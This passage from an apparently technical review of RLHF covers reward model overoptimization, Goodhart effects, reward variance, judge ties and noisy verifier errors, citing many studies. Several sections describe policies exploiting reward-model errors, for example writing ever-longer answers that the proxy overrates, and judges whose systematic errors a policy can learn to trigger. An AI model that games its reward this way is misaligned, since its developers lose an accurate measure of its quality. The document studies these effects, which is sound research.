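More training data also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, but using four times as many comparisons gave a much better result. The researchers suspected that two proxies with the same error on held-out pairs would withstand optimization equally well, even if they differed in size and amount of training data. If so, held-out error would be a good guide to the quality of the trained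 policy, but they found only weak evidence for this hypothesis.

Using a larger policy or adding a KL penalty made less difference than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance from the starting policy. The KL penalty worked like stopping early, since the gold score at any given distance was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result may depend on their training settings.

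The same curve appears with DPO and similar methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to policies trained with these methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supplied the missing rule for how reward grows with the amount of data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They selected or reweighted answers from a pool of 8,192 per prompt and didn't train any policies. As the number of comparisons $M$ grew 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold reward rose in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which increases by only 40% over that range.

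A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers, so it can at most identify the best of them. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 1,200 answers lies at most 3.8 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 600,000 at most 5.2. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL divergence worth allowing grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Their square-root rule has less support for the smallest proxy, where a plain logarithm fitted about equally well.

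All of these gold scores come from models. Gao and colleagues point out that real projects also have a gap between the labels and what people want, which their design leaves out. A proxy may also share some of the gold model's mistakes because both are language models, and those mistakes would not show up in the gold scores.

### Why the highest score overstates quality

Part of the gap between proxy and gold scores comes from selection alone. Suppose an answer's true quality is 4, 5 or 6 and the reward model's error is −1, 0 or +1, with every combination equally likely. The proxy score is the true quality plus the error.

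| Proxy score | Possible quality and error | Average quality | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 + 1 | 6 | +1 |
| 6 | 6 + 0, 5 + 1 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 6 − 1, 5 + 0, 4 + 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 − 1, 4 + 0 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 4 − 1 | 4 | −1 |

This reward model has no bias, since its errors average zero over all answers. But the highest-scoring answers are the ones where the error happened to be positive. An answer that scores 7 looks two points better than average but is really one point better. Training that favors high scores therefore favors positive errors as well as quality.

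Researchers call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Gao and colleagues give the general rule. If quality $X$ and error $Z$ are independent and normally distributed, the expected share of an answer's apparent advantage that is real is

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

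The two variances in the table are equal, so $\lambda$ is one half. If both are 1, the answer with the highest proxy score in a group of eight would score 2.0 points above average, but its true quality would be only 1.0 point above average. A perfect reward model would pick an answer whose true quality is 1.4 points above average.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses the same assumptions to connect $\lambda$ with accuracy. Its equations imply that a reward model with 70% accuracy on random pairs delivers about 35% of the improvement it appears to deliver. The share is about 65% at 80% accuracy and about 90% at 90% accuracy. If this relationship always held, accuracy would determine how good the policy gets, and every gain in accuracy would help.

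This can't fully explain the fall in the gold score, because under these assumptions the gold score keeps rising with the proxy score, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to what they call extremal Goodhart. Training pushes the policy toward answers unlike any the reward model learned from, where the patterns it learned no longer hold. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the original data, so the reward model learned to reward length. The policy then writes answers so long that extra length no longer helps, but the reward model's score keeps rising. Testing the reward model on ordinary answers can miss this kind of error completely.

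### Experiments that varied accuracy

The clearest support for the idea that accuracy helps comes from a video game. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) trained a 103-million-parameter agent to imitate people playing *Bleeding Edge*, a team combat game. Players start each match by running to one of three launch pads, and the researchers wanted the agent to always choose the same one. They trained reward models on between 100 and 500,000 comparisons of recorded runs, labelled automatically to favor runs that ended at the chosen pad and, among those, the faster ones. They then trained the agent for 9,600 episodes with each reward model.

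When the target was the left pad, every reward model trained the agent to reach it consistently, and the more accurate ones generally produced better results. However, this task is unusually easy to judge, since success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion and about 100 comparisons were enough for an accuracy above 90%. The researchers also updated only the last layer of the agent's network, which limited how far it could drift toward behavior that the reward model misjudged.

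When the right pad was the target, the agent reached it only about 40% of the time after the same training. The problem was the starting agent's behavior, not the reward models. Only 1% of its successful runs to the right pad began on the right, so in the half of episodes that started there, it almost never did anything for the reward to reinforce. Even an accurate reward can only strengthen behavior that the policy already shows sometimes. The researchers fixed this by first having the agent imitate the 20% of recorded runs that the reward model scored highest.

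Wen, Lou and colleagues tested the idea on language models with a design that varies accuracy directly. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Every model then served in turn as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs of gold model and proxy. They measured each proxy's accuracy on answer pairs from RewardBench, a widely used test for reward models, and optimized a policy against every reward model. To grade the result, they calculated how much of the possible improvement the policy had achieved:

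$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average gold reward, $\pi$ is the policy optimized against the proxy, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and $\pi^*$ is a policy optimized directly against the gold model with the same settings. A value of 0.8 means that optimizing against the proxy produced 80% of the improvement that optimizing against the gold model did.

Accuracy and this measure had a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. The researchers call the relationship weak. That seems a little harsh, but proxies with similar accuracy did lead to quite different policies. The gold score hardly fell under best-of-n when the gold standard was the model trained on unaltered labels, but it fell for nearly every proxy when the gold standard was the model with 15% of its labels reversed.

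These correlations are less certain than they would be with 90 independent pairs, because all the pairs come from the same ten reward models. They may also be higher than in practice, because the ten models shared the same architecture and source data and differed mainly in how many labels were wrong. Reward models from different developers also differ in which mistakes they make, which a single accuracy figure doesn't capture.

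Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, report a more surprising result: the best policies came from reward models with moderate accuracy. They trained three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. To vary accuracy, the researchers used reward models that had trained for different numbers of steps:

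| Quality scored | Accuracy of the reward models used in training | Accuracy of the reward model used for evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

The last column is the main reason for doubt. Chen, Zhu and colleagues used another reward model, not human judges, to determine which policy was best, and it was barely more accurate than the best reward model used in training. An evaluator that is wrong on 22–30% of its test cases can easily rank the wrong policy higher when the differences are small. The results are also presented as three-dimensional surfaces without correlations, and picking the highest point on a bumpy surface tends to select a policy whose measured score is too high.

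The paper's explanation also changes from task to task. For relevance, the best reward model gave higher and more variable scores than the most accurate one. For factuality, the best model's scores were higher but less variable, and for completeness they were lower but more variable. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so their spread may well matter too, but this experiment doesn't establish how. The result is a good reason not to assume that the last few points of accuracy always help, but it is weak evidence that they do harm.

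*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect exceptions. It argues that ranking accuracy treats every departure from the true reward as harmful, even though different errors affect training in different ways. For example, a mistake about an answer that the policy almost never writes has little effect on training, but it lowers measured accuracy as much as a mistake about a common answer.

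### Which accuracy test predicts the policy

Wen, Lou and colleagues found that the choice of test pairs affects how well accuracy predicts the quality of the policy, as expected if some mistakes matter more than others. The most informative pairs combined a top-ranked answer with a middling one for PPO, and a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-n. They suggest that PPO changes the policy more, so most of its later answers are good by the original standard and the reward model has to distinguish good answers from very good ones.

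Testing reward models on answers from the policy's own starting model slightly raised the correlation between their accuracy and the policy's quality for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but lowered it for best-of-n, from 0.75 to 0.64. Using five answers per prompt instead of two helped a little with both methods. Calibration error barely correlated with the policy's quality, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. Testing on the same subject didn't always help either. Under PPO, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of only 0.15 with the policy's improvement on mathematics.

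In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the full training process on one base model with several different reward models, then put the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena for people to vote on. They compared 12 measures of reward-model quality with those votes. Among the top reward models, a higher RewardBench score was associated with a worse policy.

Frick and colleagues blame the way researchers usually build such tests. Often someone creates the bad answer in a pair by damaging a good one, or an LLM judge supplies the label. When a reward model is used to train a policy, it instead has to choose between several natural answers from that policy. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts. The first consists of 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on answers from 20 leading models. The second uses prompts from standard tests with known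 solutions. For each prompt, one of four models wrote 32 answers, and the reward model has to find the correct ones. The researchers dropped most prompts that a model nearly always got right or wrong.

In this second part, the best reward model picked the correct answer over an incorrect one from the same model 69% of the time, and a reward model with 340 billion parameters did so only 61% of the time. LLM judges did no better, and their accuracy depended heavily on their instructions. Claude 3.5 scored 68% with one set and 59% with another. On programming problems, many reward models also showed overoptimization, meaning that beyond a certain point they picked worse answers when given more to choose from. The pairs resemble what a judge sees in a GRPO response group, so a score of over 90% on an easier benchmark is a poor guide to how often a judge will choose correctly within such a group.

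A recent comparison fits this pattern. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that lists the differences between two answers, marks which ones matter, turns those into a rubric, and then picks a winner. They used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on preferences from this judge and from several other sources, including ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, and RubricRM, a judge that writes rubrics. The last column of the table averages three win rates from two automatic benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. Without DPO, the policy averaged 40.3%.

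| Source of preferences | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy | Policy's average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 90.4% | 67.7% | 42.2% |
| RubricRM | 82.7% | 70.0% | 47.1% |
| RightDiff, 4B | 84.8% | 74.1% | 47.1% |
| RightDiff, 8B | 86.1% | 76.1% | 48.7% |

Of the four judges, ArmoRM had the highest accuracy on RewardBench but produced the worst policy. RM-Bench, which penalizes judges for being swayed by style, ranks the four in nearly the same order as their policies' win rates. Four judges are too few to prove that RM-Bench is the better predictor, but the reversal on RewardBench agrees with what Frick and colleagues saw in human votes. The headline figure in *RIGHTDIFF*, an average of the two benchmarks, ranks ArmoRM above RubricRM, 79.1% to 76.3%.

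The experiment provides less evidence about reinforcement learning. DPO is an offline method, so the policy can't try new answers during training and be rewarded for those the judge overrates. The win rates are also based on judgments by LLMs, not people.

### How accuracy decays during training

During reinforcement learning, the policy changes, and so do the answers the reward model has to judge. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why accuracy on the original answers doesn't last. No reward model can represent human preferences perfectly, so the reward model's training finds the closest fit on the answers in its data, which usually come from the starting policy. Once the policy writes different answers, a different reward model would fit best. Even unlimited comparisons from the starting policy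 wouldn't solve this, because they would only improve the fit on that policy's answers.

They demonstrate the decay in a toy problem, in which the policy picks points on a square and the true reward has many peaks and valleys. The reward model is a tiny neural network that can capture only the rough shape of the true reward. It starts out accurate on the points the policy tends to pick. As the policy changes, the reward model's accuracy on pairs of newly picked points drops quickly, and the true reward rises early and then falls.

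Their remedy reuses the old labels but gives more weight to pairs that resemble the policy's current answers. If the starting policy is $\pi_1$ and the current one is $\pi_i$, a pair with preferred answer $a_w$ and rejected answer $a_l$ gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(a_w)\,\pi_i(a_l)}{\pi_1(a_w)\,\pi_1(a_l)}$$

If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write a pair of answers, that pair counts three times as much when the reward model is retrained. This requires no new answers or labels.

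The researchers tested retraining the reward model during PPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 1-billion-parameter policy and an 8-billion-parameter gold model. The gold model preferred summaries from standard PPO to the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. Retraining the reward model twice during the run raised this to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the labels and the final verdicts, retraining raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%.

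It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. The method also changes the KL penalty, which after each retraining pulls the policy toward its most recent version instead of the original. In a separate test with one run per method, PPO had a win rate of 59.6%, PPO with only the changed penalty had 67.5%, and the full method had 71.7%. The penalty alone accounted for about two thirds of the gain. The weights were also close to equal. The ratio can become extreme for long texts, so the researchers raised it to the power of 0.001. A pair that the current policy is a million times as likely to write then counts less than 2% more. The remaining gain may come from this slight reweighting or simply from retraining the reward model.

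Collecting new labels is the more direct solution. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the effect of dividing training into $k$ rounds and training a new reward model on the policy's latest answers before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward rises by $\beta d \log k$. The gain is greatest where overoptimization, which $\beta$ measures, is worst. However, new rounds do not reduce regressional Goodhart, because each new reward model makes its own random errors.

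A general-purpose LLM judge was not trained on the starting policy's answers, so it doesn't go out of date in quite this way. But it still misgrades some kinds of answers, and if its parameters stay fixed while the policy trains, nothing corrects those errors once the policy starts producing such answers.

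## Accurate judges whose scores do not separate answers

The experiments so far measure accuracy only by which answer gets the higher score. A judge that gives a good answer 0.51 and a bad one 0.49 is as accurate as one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1, but the two can train a policy at very different speeds. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward can train a policy arbitrarily slowly, while a far less accurate one can train the same policy quickly.

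### Reward variance

The proof depends on reward variance, which measures how far apart the scores are for answers the policy is likely to write. For a prompt $x$, a policy $\pi$ and a reward $r$, it equals

$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

One can estimate the variance of the scores by sampling many pairs of answers $y$ and $y'$ from the policy and halving the average squared difference between their scores. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, so the variances of different rewards are comparable only when the rewards are on a common scale.

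Suppose a policy has only two possible answers to a prompt. It writes the good one with probability $p$, and the judge scores that answer higher by $\Delta$. The reward variance is then $p(1-p)\Delta^2$. Training adjusts the log-odds of the good answer, and a small increase in the log-odds raises the average reward at the rate

$$\text{slope} = p(1-p)\Delta$$

If both answers are equally likely, the slope is 0.2 for the judge that scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.005 for the judge that scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both judges move the policy in the right direction, but the first judge's slope is 40 times larger. The slope can also be tiny when the judge separates the answers well. If the policy writes the good answer once in 1,000 attempts, a score gap of 0.8 gives a slope of only 0.0008.

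Earlier work had shown that the slope shrinks with the reward variance in real language models too. Razin and colleagues showed that low variance also prevents the slope from steepening quickly, so training can't start slowly and then suddenly speed up. The time the average reward needs to rise by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $\text{Var}^{-1/3}$, where $\text{Var}$ is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound holds for true quality as well as for the judge's score. It is only a lower limit, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast progress, and the proof assumes exact gradients and very small training steps.

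Accuracy doesn't measure the gaps between scores, so a reward can rank every answer correctly and still have almost no variance. The proof also uses a reward that ranks nearly every pair wrongly but scores one good answer far above the rest. Training quickly makes that answer more probable, provided the policy initially writes it often enough. This part of the proof covers only a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible answer. The problem is specific to training, because best-of-n sampling picks the top-scoring answer whatever the margin, so a perfectly accurate reward is always the best choice there.

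### A perfectly accurate reward that trains slowly

To test the theory, the researchers used Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, as the policy and ArmoRM as the gold model. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences. These differed in how many training prompts had answer pairs from the policy rather than from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth reward by multiplying the gold model's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which preserves the ranking of answers to each prompt but nearly erases the gaps between scores on that half.

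| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Trained on 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Trained on 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model with shrunken gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

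The reward with shrunken gaps raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs (of six), training on an imperfect reward model worked better than training on the gold model directly. That lead disappeared with longer training, as the gold score under the imperfect reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall.

Across the six rewards, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in gold score after one epoch, while accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. The correlation for accuracy is negative partly because the researchers designed one of only six rewards to be perfectly accurate but to train the policy slowly. The correlation for variance was also much weaker in the repeats with a 1-billion-parameter policy: 0.41 with the same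 gold model, 0.39 with a different one, and 0.26 when the starting policy had already learned from UltraFeedback answers. In that last case, the variances of the five trained reward models hardly differed.

The reward with shrunken gaps would probably not have slowed learning in standard GRPO. The experiment used RLOO, a related method that compares the scores of answers to the same prompt but doesn't divide by their standard deviation. GRPO's division would restore the gaps to nearly their full size, so the policy would learn much as it does from the original gold scores. The result therefore applies more directly to variants without the division, such as Dr. GRPO.

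### The best reward depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as on the judge. Suppose one judge gives a high score only to good answer A, another gives a high score only to good answer B, and both give the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes writes A but almost never B learns quickly from the first judge. It learns almost nothing from the second, which gives nearly all of its answers the same score. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes writes B but almost never A, so a single ranking of judges by accuracy can't show which judge is better for a given policy.

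Razin and colleagues then trained several policies with four public reward models. The table shows the mean gain in gold score over three runs, with standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.017.

| Starting policy | GRM-Gemma 2B | GRM-Llama 3B | Tulu 8B | RM-Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench score* | *88.4* | *90.9* | *74.5* | *65.4* |
| Pythia 1B | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
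| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.101 |

The Tulu reward model was the best for one version of Llama and narrowly the worst for the other. This reversal is consistent with the differences in reward variance. Tulu had a higher variance than GRM-Llama for the first version (0.600 against 0.562) and a lower one for the second (0.299 against 0.323), with similar accuracy in both cases. But variance doesn't explain the Pythia result, where GRM-Gemma did best despite having the lowest variance of the four.

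With GRPO instead of RLOO, the differences for the UltraFeedback-tuned Llama fell within the spread between runs. The best reward model still depended on the policy, since GRM-Llama was the best for Llama Instruct and the worst for Pythia.

RM-Gemma is the clearest example of why a judge shouldn't be chosen for high variance alone. Its scores had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it produced the largest rise in its own score. But it was also the least accurate on the policies' answers, and the gain in gold score was the lowest or nearly the lowest.

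*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a follow-up that shares several researchers with this work, used four policies and 13 reward models, none of them artificially slowed. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold score stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A modified accuracy measure doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the overrated answer still scores below the policy's average, because training won't make such an answer more probable. This measure usually predicted the gain better, but its correlation with the gain also stayed below 0.4.

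### Small gaps and noisy scores

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can enlarge small gaps between scores, but it can't remove noise. If real differences in quality give a group's scores a standard deviation of 0.01, and random variation in the judge adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, only a fifth of an answer's apparent advantage is real, according to Gao and colleagues' formula for $\lambda$. The division enlarges the noise as much as the signal, so the share remains a fifth. Razin and colleagues give a similar reason for not multiplying all rewards by a constant, and doing so didn't change their results in preliminary tests.

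In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained agents on tasks such as planning and web navigation, and sorted the prompts into six groups by the variance of their rewards. The reward's contribution to the update grew steadily from the lowest-variance group to the highest, while the contribution from the KL penalty and a similar term stayed the same. These two terms therefore dominated the update on the lowest-variance prompts. Leaving out low-variance prompts at each step improved performance across the tasks.

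On open-ended tasks, an LLM judge's scores can fail to separate answers as the policy improves. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes judge scores that bunch between 0.8 and 0.9. When a judge scored the same answers repeatedly, its scores for one answer varied about as much as the scores of different answers in the group. On a travel-planning benchmark, training with single scores and GRPO left the policy's win rate unchanged at 16.4%.

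Their alternative has the judge compare answers in a knockout tournament, then converts the ranks into evenly spaced rewards. With the same judge models and rubrics, the win rate rose to 41.8%. The tournament judge also received the policy's reasoning and tool use, while the single-score judge received only the final answer. Because the two LLM evaluators also assessed the reasoning, some of the gain may come from the extra information rather than from ranking. Ranking also has a drawback, which is that it spreads the rewards just as widely when all eight answers are equally good.

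### Ties within a response group

When a judge's scores are coarse, two answers can get exactly the same score, and rescaling cannot separate them. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) combines a judge's score for a plan with a test of whether the plan works. If the judge gives nearly every plan the same score, only the test can rank them.

Some ties come from how the software reads the judge's output. In an example from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a judge scored a correct and an incorrect attempt from 1 to 5, and the two tied in 88 of 100 repeated evaluations. When the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, as Lee and colleagues did, there were no ties and the correct attempt ranked higher 69 times. With a 20-point scale, it ranked higher 77 times. The probabilities therefore contained useful information that the whole-number scores left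 out. But even with the 20-point scale, the incorrect attempt ranked higher 23 times, so breaking a tie can also create an error.

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked ties during training and compared them with the resulting policies. Their tie rate is the share of answer pairs within a response group that have identical rewards. For example, if six of eight answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, a tie rate of 53.6%. They also counted uniform groups, in which all eight rewards are the same and so provide no learning signal for GRPO.

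They trained two policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO on medical or science questions. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. In the standard format, it checked one rubric criterion per call, wrote a short critique, and then gave a true/false verdict. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The researchers changed one part of this format at a time and had a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, grade the trained policies on two tests per subject. Each change therefore has eight comparisons per judge, but only four for the tie rate, one per policy and subject.

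| Change to the format | Judge | Policy scored higher | Fewer ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 instead of true/false | Qwen 3B | 3 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 7 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Verdict before the critique instead of after it | Qwen 3B | 8 of 8 | 0 of 4 |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 4 of 8 | 2 of 4 |
| All criteria in one call instead of one per call | Qwen 3B | 3 of 8 | 0 of 4 |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 8 | 1 of 4 |

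### Ratings or true/false verdicts

Ratings did better than true/false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons. The researchers attribute this to finer scores, which separate answers that a true/false judge gives the same score. That explanation fits the results with GPT-OSS-20B. But ratings reduced ties just as reliably with the 3B judge, and the policy usually did no better than with true/false verdicts. The differences between the weaker judge's ratings may have been mostly noise.

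The accuracy results seem to support the idea that separating answers can matter more than judging them correctly. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate than true/false verdicts in all four settings, yet they trained better policies in seven of eight comparisons. With the 3B judge, ratings were more accurate in three of four settings but less useful for training.

The accuracy figures for true/false verdicts and ratings measure different things. For verdicts, accuracy is the share that exactly match the majority of three stronger models. For ratings, it depends on how close the judge's rating is to those models' average. If the average is 6 out of 10 and the judge gives 8, the accuracy is 0.8. Asked for a true/false verdict on the same answer, the judge and the majority might both have said "true", for an accuracy of 1. A lower figure for ratings therefore doesn't prove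 that the judge understood the answers less well. Ratings were also more repeatable in seven of eight settings, which could help training by itself.

Many of the differences between policies are also small. On one medical test, the policies trained with the 3B judge scored 0.140 with true/false verdicts and 0.139 with ratings, with standard deviations of 0.006 and 0.007 over repeated runs. The gap exceeds the sum of the two standard deviations in only five of the 16 comparisons. Four of those five favor ratings, three of them with GPT-OSS-20B. If neither format were better, ratings would still win at least 10 of 16 comparisons about 23% of the time. Winning seven of eight is less likely to be luck (about 4%), but those eight results come from only four training conditions, each tested twice. Ratings look like a reasonable choice with a capable judge, but there is little evidence for a stronger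 claim.

### The order of critique and verdict

Among three judge formats, giving the verdict before the critique produced the best or joint-best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons. The original order, with the critique first, and a verdict without a critique were each best or joint-best in three. With the 3B judge, putting the verdict first beat the original order in all eight comparisons, and the gap exceeded the combined standard deviations in five. With GPT-OSS-20B, only one gap was that large, and it favored putting the critique first. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then base a wrong verdict on it.

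Fewer ties can't explain this improvement, because the tie rate rose in all four settings with the 3B judge. On medical questions with the Qwen3 policy, for example, it rose from 38.0% to 45.5%, and the share of uniform groups rose from 8.4% to 14.2%. Verdict-first judging had the highest accuracy of the three formats in five of the eight settings, so better verdicts may have outweighed the extra ties.

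When GPT-OSS-20B judged the Qwen3 policy's medical answers in the bare-verdict format, without writing critiques, 69.4% of pairs tied and 38.8% of groups were uniform, compared with 34.8% and 6.2% in the standard format. Yet the trained policies scored almost the same, at 0.262 against 0.261 on one test and 0.323 against 0.321 on the other, so losing more than a third of the groups apparently did not hurt this policy. The tie figures cover only the first 80 steps of one run, so the other runs may have looked different.

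### Checking all criteria at once

Having the judge check the whole rubric in one call saves computation, but it produced a better policy in only six of 16 comparisons. The judge's accuracy fell in seven of eight settings and ties also increased in seven, so the experiment doesn't show whether the lower accuracy or the extra ties hurt the policy.

The 3B judge degraded most. On science questions, its tie rate rose from 32.5% to 57.0% with one policy and from 26.3% to 63.6% with the other. It also marked more criteria as met at every position in the rubric, especially in the early and middle parts. When a judge marks nearly every criterion as met, most answers get nearly full marks. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

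A further experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both the policy and the judge. Ratings did better on three of four tests, while separate and combined checking each did better on two. Putting the verdict first scored higher than the original order on three tests but clearly lower on the fourth (0.498 against 0.533). These are the best validation scores from each training run, with no measure of spread across repeated runs. As in the main experiment, an LLM did all the final grading.

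### When finer scores slow training down

Accurate partial credit can slow a policy's learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* shows why in a simplified model, where the push toward an answer is proportional to its probability times its advantage. Suppose the policy writes an excellent answer, worth 1, only 1% of the time, and a mediocre one, worth 0.8, 30% of the time. Everything else is worth −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the two answers have advantages of 1.44 and 1.24, but the mediocre one gets about 26 times the push because it is more common. The policy can then settle on the mediocre answer and take a very long time to leave it, so wrongly giving that answer a low score would speed up learning.

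The researchers saw this happen when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each answer. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When the policy already satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, half points could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When the constraints were about equally hard at the start, both rewards tended to work. In some cases, half points worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

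Intermediate scores may also be less reliable. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) found that LLM judges agreed less with one another and with human experts on "partially satisfied" than on the other verdicts. The team therefore reduced the three verdict levels to two for training, and reports that the rewards then separated answers better.

Finer scores also create more tiny differences for GRPO to inflate when it divides by the group's standard deviation, as it did with the lone 7 among seven 6s. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trains a language model to recommend items, with a reward equal to the share of people who named the item. Suppose 40 people responded. If one answer in a group matches a single person's choice and the others match nobody's, that answer gets the same advantage as if all 40 had chosen it. In one run with this reward, the KL divergence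 rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Another model trained normally on the same reward with a control on length, so the researchers describe the problem as a worst case.

### Evidence that accuracy still matters

Accuracy still matters. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with low accuracy on the policy's own answers trained it poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, even when they were accurate on UltraFeedback answers. Policies trained with accurate rewards also usually reached a given gold score with less drift from the starting policy. Their theorem concerns how fast quality rises early in training, and a less accurate reward can raise quality faster at first but still produce a worse policy in the end.

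Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, report a case where the more accurate judge did train the better policy. They compared an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes true/false verdicts with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge that writes none. Instead, a small classifier trained on GPT-4o's verdicts uses the smaller model's internal activations to estimate the probability that an answer meets a criterion. On fixed answers to science questions, the small judge matched GPT-4o much better, with a macro-F1 score (which counts met and unmet criteria equally and has a maximum of 1) of 0.835 against 0.609. Used as the reward in GRPO, the small judge raised the policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643, while the larger judge raised it to 0.594 and took over ten times as long to judge answers.

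The small judge was more accurate than the larger one, but it also returned probabilities instead of only true or false, so either difference could explain the better policy. Training a third policy on the small judge's probabilities, rounded to true or false, would help separate the two effects.

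## Random errors and errors the policy can learn to trigger

On tasks with an answer key, researchers can control a judge's mistakes instead of only measuring them. They start with a checker that is always right, make it give wrong verdicts at a chosen rate or on a chosen kind of answer, and use the key to track the policy's true accuracy. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. A random error occurs with a probability that depends only on whether the answer is right. A systematic error depends on something in the question or the answer, such as a keyword, so the policy may be able to learn to trigger or avoid it.

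### How random errors weaken the reward

Suppose the correct reward $r^*$ is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. The judge accepts good answers at its true-positive rate (TPR) and bad ones at its false-positive rate (FPR). If its errors are random, the average reward $r$ for an answer is

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \text{FPR} + J\,r^*, \qquad J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

Every answer gets the constant FPR, and a good answer gets $J$ on top. As Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, subtracting the group's mean removes the constant. What remains is the correct signal multiplied by $J$:

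$$\mathbb{E}[r_i - \bar{r}] = J\,(r_i^* - \bar{r}^*)$$

A judge that accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones has a $J$ of 0.6. In a group with two good answers and six bad ones, the good answers receive an average reward of 0.9 and the bad ones 0.3, so the group mean is 0.45. The good answers are 0.45 above the mean and the bad ones 0.15 below it. A perfect judge would put them 0.75 above and 0.25 below, so this judge provides 60% of the correct signal.

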